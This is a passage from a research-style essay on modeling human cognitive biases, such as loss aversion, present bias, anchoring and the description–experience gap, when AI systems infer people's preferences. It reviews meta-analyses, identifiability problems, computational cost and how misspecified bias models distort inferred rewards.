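where n is the number of observations and s is the standard deviation of the error in each. This is the shrinkage rule again, with a reliability that grows as data accumulate. In the invented anchoring example, the weight is 0.2 after one answer, 0.5 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. A new user starts at the population average and gradually gets an individual estimate, without the designer having to decide when to switch.

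For real anchoring questions, whose answers correlate at 0.13, the weight would reach about 0.47 after six questions and 0.7 after sixteen. This assumes that all the questions measure the same tendency, which Röseler and colleagues doubt.

Pooling reduces the damage from noise, but it can't add information that the behavior doesn't contain. In the object-swapping experiment, Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated λ from only three statements of preference per person. Their hierarchical model gave the same estimate to everyone who had made the same statements about the same objects. The model also couldn't determine the spread of λ from the data alone, so the researchers had to fix in advance how strong a preference must be before a person rates two objects differently. Other values for this threshold fit the data almost equally well but implied very different spreads. Since the spread controls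 how far each estimate shrinks, each person's estimated λ depended partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

Collecting data from more people also doesn't correct a wrong formula. Chapman and colleagues note that in the 2011 survey with 56 gambles, the median λ ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the assumed form of the model. The lowest value would mean that people are extremely loss-tolerant, and the highest would mean that they are twice as loss-averse as the textbook figure implies. Pooling people's data also can't distinguish between parameters that have the same effect on choices, a problem that grows with the number of biases in a model.

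The population in the model also has to resemble the people who will use the system. If a designer estimates the distribution of λ from students, the model will overestimate a loss-tolerant user's loss aversion until it has enough evidence about that user. Chapman and colleagues started with a range of λ values centered on 2.3. Their ten-question test found slightly fewer loss-tolerant people than their twenty-question test, which would be expected if the starting range still influenced some estimates.

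The shape of the distribution matters for the same reason. In the population split between a λ of 1 and a λ of 2.91, a single bell curve would pull everyone's estimate toward 1.955, a value nobody has. A designer who suspects distinct types can use a hierarchical model with several groups. For a user with few recorded choices, the system should keep the whole range of plausible values instead of a single best estimate. It can then treat a refusal of the $150 flip as probably loss aversion while allowing that the person may need the $100 for rent.

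## Do biases keep their size and direction in new settings?

Many biases shrink or grow when the task changes, and a few reverse. Anchoring nearly vanished when people rolled a die to produce the anchor, and people's willingness to accept a coin-flip bet depended on which other bets they had seen. A designer who measures a bias in one task and builds it into a model of another assumes that it carries over, which few researchers have tested directly.

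### Reading the odds or learning them

The evidence that people overweight unlikely outcomes comes mostly from gambles with stated odds. In ordinary life, people usually have to learn from experience how often something happens, such as a first date going well.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues compared the two ways of learning. One group read descriptions of gambles and chose between them. The other group started with no information and could draw sample outcomes from each option, free of charge and for as long as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, report how many people took the gamble in four of the choices:

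| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In three of the four choices, the majority preference reversed between people who read the odds and people who sampled the outcomes. Those who read the odds mostly behaved as prospect theory predicts. Those who sampled acted as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight, whether it was the prize of 32 or the one-in-five chance of winning nothing. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

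Much of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience comes from small samples. In a 2004 study, the typical participant drew 15 times, or about seven times per option. In seven draws from a gamble that pays 32 one time in ten, a person has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. Wulff and colleagues pooled 80 data sets in which people sampled before choosing. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they had missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of choices, and the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1%.

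In their meta-analysis, Wulff and colleagues found an average gap between choices from described odds and choices from experienced odds of 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices that favored or avoided the rare outcome, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that fit prospect theory. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. To predict the size of the gap, a designer therefore needs to know what the options were as well as how the person learned the odds.

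Modeling a bias in the wrong direction can badly distort estimates of what a person values. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses a reliable cafe over a restaurant that serves a wonderful meal one time in ten and a worthless one otherwise. If we model them as a planner with the textbook weighting, which treats the 10% chance as 19%, we infer that the wonderful meal is worth less than 5.4 cafe meals to them. But if experience has led them to act as if the chance were 5%, the meal could be worth up to 20 cafe meals. A model with no distortion would set the limit at 10, which is still too low but closer. If the person has never happened to get the wonderful meal, their choice doesn't show how much they would like it.

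### How learning disappeared from the experiments

The gap matters beyond gambles because most of the evidence on biases comes from people who read about a situation once and answer once. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, examined 604 experiments on updating beliefs, judging combinations of events, framing, and anchoring. Written descriptions have dominated these experiments since 1974, when Tversky and Kahneman published their influential article on heuristics and biases. Sixteen of the 18 tasks in that article relied solely on descriptions.

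Earlier researchers had a more favorable view of human judgment. In 1967, Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory was a good starting point for describing how people reason. In a typical experiment, the experimenter flipped a coin to choose between two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Participants saw 12 chips from the chosen bag, one at a time, and after each chip they estimated the probability that the bag was the mostly red one. If 8 of the 12 chips are red, the correct final estimate is 97%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, as if they gave too much weight to the starting odds. Ward Edwards, who led much of this work, called this error conservatism.

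In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky presented the same kind of problem as a short text with a single question and concluded that people give the starting odds too little weight. In a later version, participants read personality sketches of people drawn from a group of 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, and largely judged each person's profession by the sketch. This bias, called base-rate neglect, appears in most catalogs of biases. A designer who relied on the earlier experiments would correct in the opposite direction from one who relied on the later ones.

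Lejarraga and Hertwig think the reversal happened partly because experiments removed opportunities to learn, though they allow for other causes. Their count of methods can't establish this, because the experiments also differed in content and in the numbers participants worked with. But it does show that a model of someone who makes the same kind of choice every day is based mostly on studies in which participants made that choice only once.

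### Present bias for money, effort and food

Alice, who put off her paper until the ninth day, was a hyperbolic discounter. Economists usually study this kind of impatience with a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

$$U = u_0 + q\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \cdots)$$

Here u₀ is what the person enjoys or suffers now, u₁ is the same for the next period, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and q is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. A q of 1 means no present bias, and a q of 0.75 means that everything after the present loses a quarter of its value. (Economists usually write q as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.)

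The size of q depends on what people are waiting for. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. For money, q was 0.938 after a correction for selective reporting (margin of error 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume, such as food.

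Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found a similar split in a narrower set of experiments, in which people divide money or tedious work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. Depending on the method, the average q (where 1 means no present bias) was 0.98 or 0.99 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. The effort figure is less certain because it comes from only nine studies. Two corrections for selective reporting put it between 0.90 and 0.93, but a third put it at 0.99, which is hardly any present bias.

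Most researchers explain the weak result for money by pointing out that people enjoy what they buy with it, which may be weeks after they receive it. Small differences in payment timing also seem to matter. Imai and colleagues found more present bias for money when participants got the "immediate" payment before leaving the experiment than when it arrived later that day.

The choice of q makes a large difference for Alice. Suppose that writing the paper today would be as unpleasant for her as losing $100, that waiting until tomorrow would add $10 to that cost, and that the reward for finishing is the same either way. With a q of 0.88, tomorrow's $110 cost feels like $96.80 today, so she waits. With a q of 0.938, the value from studies of money, it feels like $103.18, so she starts today. A modeler who used 0.938 could therefore explain a one-day delay only by assuming that she finds the work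 more unpleasant, equivalent to losing at least $151. With a q of 0.88, the same delay implies a cost of at least $73.

The split between money and other rewards isn't universal. In a separate experiment, Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found strong present bias for both money and food. The two biases were moderately correlated across students, and the measures predicted alcohol consumption and academic performance. Perhaps students with little money spend it as soon as they get it, which would make cash work much like food. A rule that sets q close to 1 whenever money is involved would have failed for these students.

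### Do practice and high stakes remove biases?

Economists have long suspected that people outgrow their biases when they have practice, feedback and something to lose. The best-known evidence concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once one owns it. In 2003, John List reported an experiment at a sports card show in which people received one of two collectibles of similar value and could swap it for the other. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept what they had. Experienced traders swapped about as often as one would expect if ownership made no difference. Some of this may be selection, since people who part with things easily are more likely to take up trading. Either way, an endowment effect measured in students who were given mugs is a poor basis for a model of professional traders.

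Practice doesn't always reduce a bias, though. In the poker-chip experiments, participants made up to several hundred estimates and learned after every 12 chips which bag the chips had come from, yet they stayed conservative, revising their estimates too little in response to the evidence. In the studies of sampled gambles, the description–experience gap was smaller for choices people made later in a session, but only a few studies had recorded the order of choices. Paying people according to their choices had no clear effect on the gap.

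Raising the stakes does little to reduce these biases. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi with no incentives, with ordinary laboratory payments, or with payments 100 times as large, worth more than a month's income. The tasks covered base-rate neglect, anchoring, trouble reasoning about hypothetical cases, and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. With the highest payments, students took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved slightly or not at all, and their answers remained far from unbiased on every task.

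This result gives a designer one less reason to weaken a bias term when a decision is important. The students evidently tried harder but still didn't know the method they needed. The result may not extend to present bias or loss aversion, because people could show those biases while knowing exactly what they are doing. Outside a laboratory, someone with a month's income at stake can also ask a friend or wait a week.

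Repeated decisions also differ from single ones because people can often act, see what happens and adjust, as they do when walking through a crowd. The psychologist Robin Hogarth pointed out in 1981 that an error in one step may matter little if the next step corrects it. A system that watches someone revise a travel plan five times should therefore give the final version more weight than the first. A bias measured in one-off answers may be stronger than the bias in that final version.

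### Fitting a model in one place and testing it in another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested how well models of risky choice carry over from one group of people to another. They used data from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Participants had named the sure amount they considered as good as a gamble with two possible outcomes. The researchers fitted each model to one group, used it to predict another group's answers, and repeated this across pairs of groups.

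Two of the models came from economics. Expected utility had one adjustable parameter, and a version of prospect theory had four. The other two were "black boxes", flexible algorithms that search for patterns in the data without a theory of choice. One, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts gambles using a series of yes-or-no questions.

Some groups are harder to predict than others, so the raw error is hard to interpret. Andrews and colleagues therefore also divided it by the best result anyone could have got with the new group's own data:

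$$\text{normalized transfer error} = \frac{\text{error on the new group after fitting elsewhere}}{\text{lowest error of any model fitted to the new group}}$$

A value of 1 means that fitting the model elsewhere did not reduce its accuracy. A third measure, transfer deterioration, compares the model only with itself. It divides the same transfer error by the error the model would have made if the researchers had refitted it to the new group. A designer can use it to judge how much collecting new data would help.

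When the researchers trained and tested the models on the same group, the black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's. The order changed when they tested the models on a different group from the one used for training. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of these transfers, the normalized error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often predicted well in a new group, but its errors were very large when it didn't.

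The black boxes transferred poorly because the gambles were new, not because the people were. Thirty of the groups came from a study that gave almost the same 27 gambles to people in 30 countries, and all the models transferred about equally well among these groups. The data therefore don't support the explanation that flexible algorithms memorize the quirks of the people they learn from.

An example from the paper shows why. Suppose we fit a decision tree and an expected utility model to a single fact, that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. We then use each model to predict the value of a gamble that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise. The decision tree predicts $3, the only value in its data, although the gamble can't pay less than $10. The expected utility model has a formula that relates the two gambles, so it can use the first value to estimate how much people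 dislike risk, and it predicts a little under $11.

This supports using formulas from psychology and economics, including the ones a designer would write into a planner. It is stronger evidence than a close fit within one group, because prospect theory's formula can fit most patterns of answers to two-outcome gambles, whether real or invented. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) makes this point and also cites a study of cash-transfer programs in which economic models produced better policy recommendations for new places than black boxes did. Liang, who also worked on the transfer study, thinks more evidence is needed to establish how widely the result applies.

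The evidence is further limited for reward inference because every test moved from one set of two-outcome gambles to another, a much shorter step than from gambles to health plans. The tests also measured accuracy in predicting answers, whereas a reward learner must correctly separate what people want from how they err. The same method could test that more directly, since Andrews and colleagues note that it works for parameters as well as predictions. A designer with estimates of λ from a dozen tasks could calculate how much the estimates usually differ from one task to another.

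### A switch for each context

One response to this variation is to let the context set the parameter. The planner would overweight rare events when the person has read the odds and underweight them when the person has learned the odds from experience. It would use a q of 0.94 for money, 0.88 for effort and 0.75 for food.

Each switch requires the designer to assume where one context ends and the next begins. Some choices fit more than one context. Someone choosing a restaurant may have read 400 reviews and eaten there twice, and a gift card is partly money and partly lunch. If the planner puts such a choice in the wrong category, it may apply a correction with the wrong sign. Extra parameters also made refitting more valuable in the transfer study because, roughly speaking, models with more adjustable parameters could lose more performance when moved to a new group.

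A bias may appear to reverse in a new setting while its cause stays the same. If so, the modeler should model the cause and not the reversal. Present bias for money shows how this might work. Suppose a person values later enjoyment at 0.75 times enjoyment today (a q of 0.75), and spends a fifth of any payment on the day it arrives and the rest later. Then $100 today is worth 20 + 0.75 × 80 = $80, and $100 later is worth $75. An experimenter who assumed that people enjoy money when it arrives would calculate a q of 75/80, or about 0.94, which is almost exactly the meta-analytic figure. The same present bias produces both values of q, so the modeler needs to know when the person spends the money.

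The contradiction between conservatism and base-rate neglect might disappear in a similar way. Lejarraga and Hertwig mention that random error pulls probability judgments toward the middle of the scale, which can look like either bias depending on the numbers in the task. Suppose people take the square root of the correct odds, which moves their answers halfway to even odds on a logarithmic scale. This formula produces both errors with the same parameter. For the bag with 8 red chips out of 12, people will answer 84% instead of 97%, which looks like conservatism. For a sketch that doesn't help tell whether someone is one of the 30 engineers or the 70 lawyers, they will put the chance of an engineer at 40% instead of 30%, which looks like base-rate neglect.

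Part of the description–experience gap comes from which outcomes people have seen. A planner that tracks a person's own experience can reproduce that part without assuming any change in how the person weighs probabilities. In some experiments that let people see every outcome in its true proportion, people still gave rare events too much weight after sampling, though less than after reading a description.

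None of these explanations is complete. People feel effort as they make it, so if present bias applied equally to everything people feel, it should be as strong for effort as for food. The meta-analysis found it weaker for effort. Wulff and colleagues found that some of the description–experience gap remained even when sampling error was almost gone. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) say that the leading explanation, that people weigh probabilities differently after experience, still lacks a formal account of why they would. A designer can start by modeling what the person has seen and when they feel the reward, since a system can sometimes record both, and add a switch only if a clear difference remains.

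## What does it cost to model many biases at once?

Modeling many biases at once takes computing time and data. Good algorithms save most of the computing time but only slightly reduce the data needed. When two biases push a person's choices the same way, a system must observe a lot of behavior, or behavior in unusual situations, to tell the biases apart.

Modeling many biases at once takes more computing because the number of possible human models grows quickly. If each bias is either present or absent, ten biases give 2^10 = 1,024 possible models, and thirty give about 1.07 billion. Biases also differ in strength. If each of ten biases can have five strengths, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations.

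For each setting, the system must solve the planning problem for every candidate reward function. With 1,000 candidate rewards and a planner that takes a thousandth of a second per problem, one pass through all the combinations takes 113 days.

### Avoiding the full count

A designer can avoid checking every setting by using a sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from one combination of wants and biases, proposes a small change, and checks whether the new combination explains the behavior better. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse combination, so it keeps exploring. Over thousands of steps, it spends most of its time on plausible combinations.

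*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used this method to estimate four preference parameters and five behavioral parameters together. The behavioral parameters included how often a player plans only one step ahead and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. The players were language models, not people, in games about shared resources.

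Another method keeps a sample of candidate combinations of parameter values and reweights them after each choice. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) used it in *Inferring Hidden Motives* to model how people work out what someone else values by watching them divide money. A full grid with nine values for each of nine parameters has about 387 million points. In simulations with one to nine parameters, the weighted sample gave nearly the same answers as the full grid (correlations above 0.993) and was usually far faster.

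Gradient methods calculate the slope for each parameter, which is how much a small change in it would affect the fit, then adjust all the parameters at once. Ten biases need only ten slopes per step. A bias that is either on or off has no slope, so the designer has to give each bias a strength that can shrink to zero. These methods can also stop at a setting that fits better than nearby ones but isn't the best overall, and they return one setting when the designer may want the range of plausible ones.

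All of these methods still have to run the planner for each combination they try. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) reduced this computation by assuming that people plan a few steps at a time. The observer's program can then plan a few steps at a time too, extending its guesses only as the person acts. In one test, a computer-security task with 20 possible goals and about 10^30 possible states, a standard method that plans for every goal in advance spent five hours preparing and then did no better than guessing. The new method prepared for about six minutes and had identified the right goal in 87% of cases by the halfway point.

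### Why the data run out

Modeling several biases at once can require much more data, even with faster algorithms. In a simple linear model, if the effects of two biases on choices correlate at 0.9 across the situations a system observes, estimating one bias takes about five times as many observations as it would if the designer already knew the other. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many. Each added bias may overlap in this way with a bias already in the model or with something the person wants.

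The lunch study by Evans and colleagues is a small example of the problem. Their model describes an agent by how much it likes each restaurant, what it believes about which ones are open, how random its choices are, and whether it discounts future rewards and, if so, how steeply and whether it foresees doing so. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a moment later, so a donut store can tempt an agent that would get more overall from the vegetarian cafe. The program tried a limited set of values for each property and calculated how likely the observed walk was under each combination.

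In one version of the detour to the cafe, the route passes a closed noodle shop. The agent may prefer the cafe and be avoiding the donut store, it may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or its choices may be mostly random. The inferences also depend on one another. The walk suggests that the agent likes noodles a lot if it was confident that the shop was open, but is no evidence that it likes them if it knew the shop was closed.

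Forty people saw this walk without any background and wrote down their explanations. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations, and both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above avoiding temptation. In another experiment, people knew that the agent had accurate information. They had also seen two earlier walks suggesting that it preferred the cafe, and they rated avoiding temptation highest. The walk was essentially the same, so the change came from what people knew about the agent's beliefs and earlier choices.

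Temptation scored low in the first case because it explains the walk only for a narrow range of values. The cafe has to be better than the donuts, but not so much better that the agent could have walked past the donut store safely. Bayesian inference spreads an explanation's probability over all the values it allows, so an explanation that works for only a few of them scores low. This penalizes biases the model doesn't need. But the size of the penalty depends on the designer's choices. If the designer doubles the range of values the model considers, an explanation that works only in the same narrow band gets about half the score on the same evidence.

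Agreement with human observers also doesn't prove that the model is right, since the observers may misread people in the same way the model does. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

The amount of data needed depends on the task, but the published examples needed a lot. Abels and colleagues had each language model play 1,400 short games for every type of game and set of instructions, and few people would play that many. Even with that much data, a low contribution to a shared fund could mean that the player cared little about others, planned only one step ahead, or discounted later benefits. They therefore started by assuming that players make few systematic errors and revised that assumption where the data contradicted it. With only short series of choices from real people, Stanley and colleagues couldn't separate how random a participant thought the other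 person was from how randomly the participant answered, so they merged the two into one parameter.

Collecting more behavior of the same kind may never show which explanation of it is correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behavior doesn't determine rewards, beliefs and discounting together without further assumptions. Changing the situation can help. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a series of deliberate interventions by the system can separate users with confirmation bias from unbiased users whose actions would otherwise look the same.

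### Trade-offs inside prospect theory

Prospect theory has only a few parameters, and even these are hard to estimate separately. Suppose that in 22% of trials, a person accepts a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. If we ignore curvature, a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 and a rationality parameter (β) of 0.05 per dollar produce this rate. A λ of 2.5 and a β of 0.025 per dollar produce the same rate. The second pair describes someone who dislikes losses more but chooses more randomly.

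Raising the prize to $250 would distinguish these two people, because the first would then accept 78% of the time and the second 50%. Repeating the original flip wouldn't, even a thousand times. A designer who can choose the questions should therefore vary the amounts, but a system that learns from everyday behavior can't control which choices it observes.

λ also trades off against the exponent for losses. A λ of 2 with an exponent of 0.8 gives a $100 loss the same weight as a λ of 1.26 with an exponent of 0.9. For losses between $50 and $200, the two versions differ by at most about 7%, which ordinary noise in people's choices would easily hide.

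Researchers check for such problems by simulating people with known parameters and seeing whether the fitting method recovers them. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) ran this kind of test in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. According to *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, they found that λ was hard to recover and its estimates correlated with the exponent for losses. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* adds that how well researchers can recover one parameter depends on the values of the others and on the design of the experiment. So no fixed number of questions is enough for everyone.

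Fitting many people together helps somewhat. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that this makes individual estimates significantly more reliable. A simpler option is to drop a parameter, but that changes the meaning of the remaining ones. For example, someone with a λ of 2 and an exponent of 0.8 for both gains and losses will accept an even coin flip only if the gain is at least 2.38 times the loss, so a model without curvature will estimate a λ of 2.38. That estimate works for similar flips, but it is too high to reuse in a model that includes curvature.

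### Biases that change each other's effects

Measuring each bias separately isn't enough to predict their combined effect, because it can depend on the order in which the planner applies them. Suppose someone owns a mug they value at $10. Loss aversion makes them ask for twice its value, and they have just considered a price of $40, which gets a weight of 0.2.

If the anchor changes how much the owner thinks the mug is worth, the value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = $16, and loss aversion doubles it to $32. If the anchor affects only the price the owner names, loss aversion first doubles the $10 value to $20, and the anchor then raises the price to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = $24. A system that assumes the first order when the second is correct will infer from the $24 price that the mug is worth $5 to its owner, half the true value, even though it models both biases at the right strength.

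A model that applies ten biases one after another can apply them in 3,628,800 orders. Many of these orders give the same prediction, since swapping two biases that each multiply a value doesn't change the result. But the designer has to know when the order does matter. Psychologists still disagree, for example, about whether anchors change what people think or only what they report, which affects where anchoring belongs in the sequence.

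Biases can also offset each other. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, combined present bias with sunk-cost bias, the reluctance to abandon something one has already paid for. In their example, a woman wants to take one yoga class, which is worth 19 to her and takes 10 in effort. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 more when she takes the class. A deluxe membership costs 4 now and makes all classes free. Someone without biases would buy the basic membership, for a total of 13 in fees and effort.

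Now suppose that any immediate cost feels twice as large to her, and that quitting feels like losing half of what she has already spent. She knows this about herself. With the basic membership, the remaining cost of 12 will feel like 24 on the day of the class. Going will feel like a loss of 5 and quitting like a loss of 0.5, so she would quit. With the deluxe membership, going will feel like a loss of 1 and quitting like a loss of 2, so she would go. She therefore buys the deluxe membership. If she had only present bias, she would expect to quit with either membership and would buy neither.

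A model without sunk-cost bias would have trouble explaining her purchase. The most natural remaining explanation would be that she wants the other classes, which is false.

In this case the second bias helps her reach her goal. In another of their examples, a student has four weeks to finish three projects. If the student foresees only a present bias, they spread the work out and do as well as an unbiased student. If they also foresee a sunk-cost bias, they realize that they would put off two projects until the last week and then finish them with great effort, so they never enroll. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a bias makes the predicted behavior worse, or even changes it in a consistent direction.

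The combination also makes planning harder. With present bias alone, the planner needs one decision for each situation the person could reach, but adding sunk costs means it needs a separate decision for each amount the person might have spent getting there. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that planning for someone who foresees both biases is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large problem. Planning remains manageable when the costs are small whole numbers. This result suggests that some of the 9,765,625 settings will take much longer to solve than others, so their number alone may not be a good measure of the total computing time.

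### Replacing many biases with a few mechanisms

If many biases have a common cause, a designer could model the cause and get the biases without listing them. The most ambitious version is resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. It assumes that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort:

$$\text{strategy} = \arg\max_{s}\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}(\text{reward} \mid s) - \text{cost}(s)\,\big]$$

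Here s is a way of making the decision, such as comparing every option or taking the first acceptable one. Suppose someone books a flight for $300 when another half hour of searching would have found it for $292. If their time is worth $20 an hour, stopping was sensible. A model that ignores search time would infer that something about the first booking was worth $8 to them.

The same cost term can cover hasty estimates, short plans and reliance on habits. It is less able to explain errors that persist when people try harder. The students in Nairobi, for example, hardly improved even with more than a month's income at stake. The cost term could still account for this if they had no better strategy available, but the designer would then need a list of the strategies each person has, which could be as long as the list of biases.

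Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a narrower mechanism. Their simulated person searches ahead until a limited search budget runs out, follows the best partial plan, and then searches again. In one puzzle, a player who wants a blue gem uses a key on the first door and can no longer reach the gem. Their program still infers that the player wanted it. Across ten such walks, the program's guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-rationality model.

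Limited search accounts for shortsighted plans, backtracking and dead ends. It leaves out distorted probabilities, dislike of losses and the influence of irrelevant numbers. The tests allowed at most 20 possible goals. The designer must also guess how people judge whether they are getting closer to a goal. In a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, the program's accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated players used a cruder rule than it assumed, though part of the drop came from the players also behaving more erratically.

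Noise in memory may explain some errors of belief. In 2012, Martin Hilbert argued that noisy storage and retrieval of information could produce eight apparently unrelated biases, including conservatism and the tendency to see relationships between unrelated events. Random errors in memory can bias estimates in a consistent direction. Suppose a person misremembers one event in ten, recalling a success as a failure or the reverse. A 90% success rate will then seem like 82%, and a 10% success rate will seem like 18%.

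One number thus replaces separate formulas for overestimating rare events and underestimating common ones. But people who learn the odds by sampling often act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. The designer would have to model the small samples these people draw as well as their memory. Memory noise also doesn't explain why someone who remembers everything correctly would put off writing a paper.

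Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff made a similar proposal for social biases in 2023. They argue that many of these come from a few basic beliefs, such as "I am good" or "my group is good", together with a tendency to process information in ways that fit existing beliefs. Someone who believes they are good will credit their successes to skill, blame their failures on bad luck, and rate themselves above average. This might considerably shorten the largely social part of a catalog. However, the proposal is verbal, and a planner would need a number for how strongly a person holds each belief and a formula for how far it distorts new evidence. The proposal also barely covers choices between gambles or between rewards now and later.

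Attention is another candidate. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who notice only some of the objects around them. A driver tends to notice an object when noticing it improves the plan by more than the effort it takes, but habits also matter. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not.

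The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer those habits from the routes they took. The estimates were good for habits involving ice and traffic cones but poor for those involving parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the drivers' desire to avoid a crash mostly outweighed their habits, so the habits with the worst possible consequences were the hardest to measure. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, estimates of three attention habits stabilized after about 12 minutes of driving.

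None of the drivers were human. The program was also given their goals, which makes the task much easier than reward inference. If a driver crosses a patch of ice and the program is given the driver's goal of avoiding crashes, it can infer that the driver didn't notice the ice. Without that information, it couldn't rule out that the driver noticed the ice but was in a hurry. Banerjee and colleagues say a next step is to infer rewards and attention together.

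One of these mechanisms can't easily replace another. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the limited-search model to include slips of the hand and confused goals, such as spelling "paer" for "pear". It then removed one kind of mistake at a time and compared each version's inferences with those of human observers. In the gem puzzle, removing planning mistakes made the model much worse when the player planned badly, and removing slips made it much worse when the player slipped. The full model matched the observers best overall in both puzzles, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.86.

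There was one exception in the spelling puzzle, where plain noisy rationality did well on planning mistakes that took only a move or two to undo. Designers who want a short list of biases may not need a separate mechanism for small errors that people quickly correct.

### Can a flexible mechanism fit anything?

A designer can't learn what a person wants from a mechanism that could explain any behavior. Resource-rational analysis is open to this objection because Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers to revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails. With enough freedom to set those limits, a researcher can make almost any choice look like the best use of someone's effort.

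Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a way to measure how flexible a model is. They generate random data that follow only a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and test how well the model can fit them. If it fits nearly all the random data, then a good fit to real data is weak evidence for the model.

Counting parameters can't replace this test, because models with the same number of parameters can produce very different ranges of behavior (*Theory as data compression*, 2026). A single mechanism with three parameters may therefore be more flexible than a list of five biases. Flexibility also depends on which parameter values the designer allows. The designer can narrow them by basing the prior on published estimates, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) does for models of risky choice.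 This is possible for loss aversion, which has hundreds of estimates, but hardly for the penalty a model assigns to a minute of thought.

A designer can also fit the mechanism to one task and use it in another without refitting it. Abels and colleagues did this with their language models and found that the settings from one game had some predictive value in the others. A mechanism for people would have to pass the same test to be worth using. If it needs three new parameters for each of ten tasks, the designer must estimate thirty numbers, three times as many as for ten biases of constant strength.

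## How much does a wrong or missing bias distort the inferred values?

A wrong or missing bias can have a negligible effect on the inferred values, or distort them so much that making no inference would be better. The distortion tends to be small when people still choose the option they prefer more often than any other, and large when the bias makes a different option their usual choice. A designer can therefore leave out some real biases, but finding out which ones usually requires simulating the intended task.

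### How errors in the model become errors in the reward

A slightly wrong human model can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for people who choose from a continuous range of actions. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

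Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20.137 degrees, and the model infers that they prefer about 20. They might be happiest at 25 but have an odd attachment to the number 20.137. That setting is such a tiny part of the range that the attachment hardly changes their behavior overall. A model that omits it can therefore be almost perfectly accurate about their behavior and still be wrong about their preferred temperature by five degrees.

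Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the oddity has to fall exactly on the actions that the system happened to observe. Their second result rules out such cases with two assumptions. The first is that a single reward function explains the person's behavior best. The second, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under these assumptions,

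$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{model error}$$

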